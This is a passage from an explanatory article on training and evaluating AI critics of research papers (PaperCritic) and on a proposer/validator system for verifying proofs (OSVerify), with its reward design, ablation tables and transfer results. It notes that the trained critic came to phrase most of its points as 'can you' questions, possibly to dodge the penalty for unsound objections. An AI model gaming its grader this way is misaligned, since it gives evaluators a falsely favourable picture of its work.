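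The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the points that were sound and substantive, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward is the ordinary F1 score, where precision is the share of the critic's points that are sound and substantive, and recall is the share of the known good points that it covers. Suppose a paper has six known good points, and a critic makes eight points, of which four are good, and covers three of the six. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, so its reward is 0.5. A critic that makes only its safest point has a precision of 1 but a recall of one sixth, so its reward is 0.29.

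Removing parts of the reward had the effects that the arithmetic predicts.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| No credit for covering known points | 65.0% | 10.3% |
| No check that points are sound | 13.1% | 53.0% |
| No check that points are substantive | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Precision counts only matches to known points | 22.3% | 47.5% |

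Without the check for soundness, the critic still covered the known objections but also raised many false ones. The last row is relevant to how SPOT is scored. When training treated every unlisted objection as false, the critic raised fewer good objections, presumably because it lost credit for real problems that nobody had recorded.

Unlike a first-error label, this reward gives the critic no credit for raising no objections. An empty list covers none of the known points, so it earns zero on any paper that has one. PaperCritic wrote almost nine points per paper on average, and GPT-5.4 judged about half of those scored to be unsound, not substantive, or both. This kind of training teaches a model to choose better objections, but it doesn't teach the model to recognize when a paper deserves none.

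On the ICLR test papers, PaperCritic had an average F1 of 45.1, compared with 11.2 for the untrained model, 39.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39.1 for Claude Opus 5. Its lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance. Opus covered 73.8 per cent of the known points but had a precision of only 29.3 per cent. The researchers also tested the untrained and trained models on other kinds of review, so this is a proper before-and-after test of transfer.

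| Task | Untrained: precision / recall | PaperCritic: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 papers from *Nature*-family journals | 34.0 / 30.0 | 76.3 / 49.7 |
| Code review | 7.7 / 8.9 | 8.3 / 17.0 |
| Legal contract review | 13.7 / 15.0 | 14.7 / 37.3 |
| Feedback on stories | not measured / 78.0 | not measured / 90.0 |

PaperCritic became better at criticizing the *Nature*-family papers, which are empirical work in the physical, biological and health sciences, far from its training data. This is good evidence that training in criticism can carry over between subjects. But PaperCritic learned from reviews of papers, so its improvement is not evidence that skill learned from mathematics can carry over.

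The gains in precision also depend on who grades the objections. On the journal papers, GPT-5.4 judged each objection directly, and the model that rewarded soundness in training had learned to imitate GPT-5.4. On code and contracts, an objection counted only if it matched a known problem, and precision barely changed. Lists of known problems understate precision, but they should do so both before and after training. A second grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave almost the same scores on the ICLR papers, so the result is not due to a quirk of GPT-5.4 alone. Both graders could still overrate the same kinds of objection.

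The critic's habit of asking questions may be such a weakness. After reinforcement learning, 71.9 per cent of its points contained the words "can you", as in a request for more evidence, up from none before. These points were rated sound more often than the rest. Asking for evidence is often the right response to an empirical claim, and it would suit the app study. But a question contains little that could be false, so a critic can also ask one to avoid the penalty for unsound objections. Points about inconsistent notation or equations were sound much less often. In one of them, PaperCritic offered a correction that was identical to the original equation.

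People have judged only a little of PaperCritic's output. Seven experts each compared its review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. Nineteen of the 35 points they picked as the best came from PaperCritic.

### Judging one objection at a time

Research on proofs has led to a similar distinction between real, serious and invented errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider a scientist who receives many AI-written solutions, few of them valid. Losing a valid one matters a lot, so they limit the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

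Their system, OSVerify, divides the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller parts of it, and lists anything that might be wrong. The validator takes one suspected error at a time, with the full solution in view, and decides whether it is not an error, a minor error or one serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if the validator is confident enough that at least one suspected error is serious. The researchers also trained the validator on suspected errors in competition proofs. The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected when at most 5 per cent of valid ones could be rejected, with gpt-oss-120b in every role.

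| Test set | Vote over 16 readings | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research proofs from First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

In the last row, training on competition mathematics improved performance on research proofs by about four percentage points. The gain on Putnam problems, which resemble the training data, was more than four times as large. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test sets, so all the figures for voting and OSVerify are somewhat optimistic. With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after correction. The account of that review omits the number of false reports.

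All of these tests concern mathematics, but the validator's task would also make sense for an empirical paper, and parts of it might be easier than finding the flaw unaided. A critic that would never think of tutoring could still check whether the app study had accounted for it, once somebody raised the question. To test directly whether the skill carries over, researchers could have the validator judge the review points that Ryu and colleagues labelled, both before and after its training on proofs, and compare both sets of verdicts with the experts' ratings.
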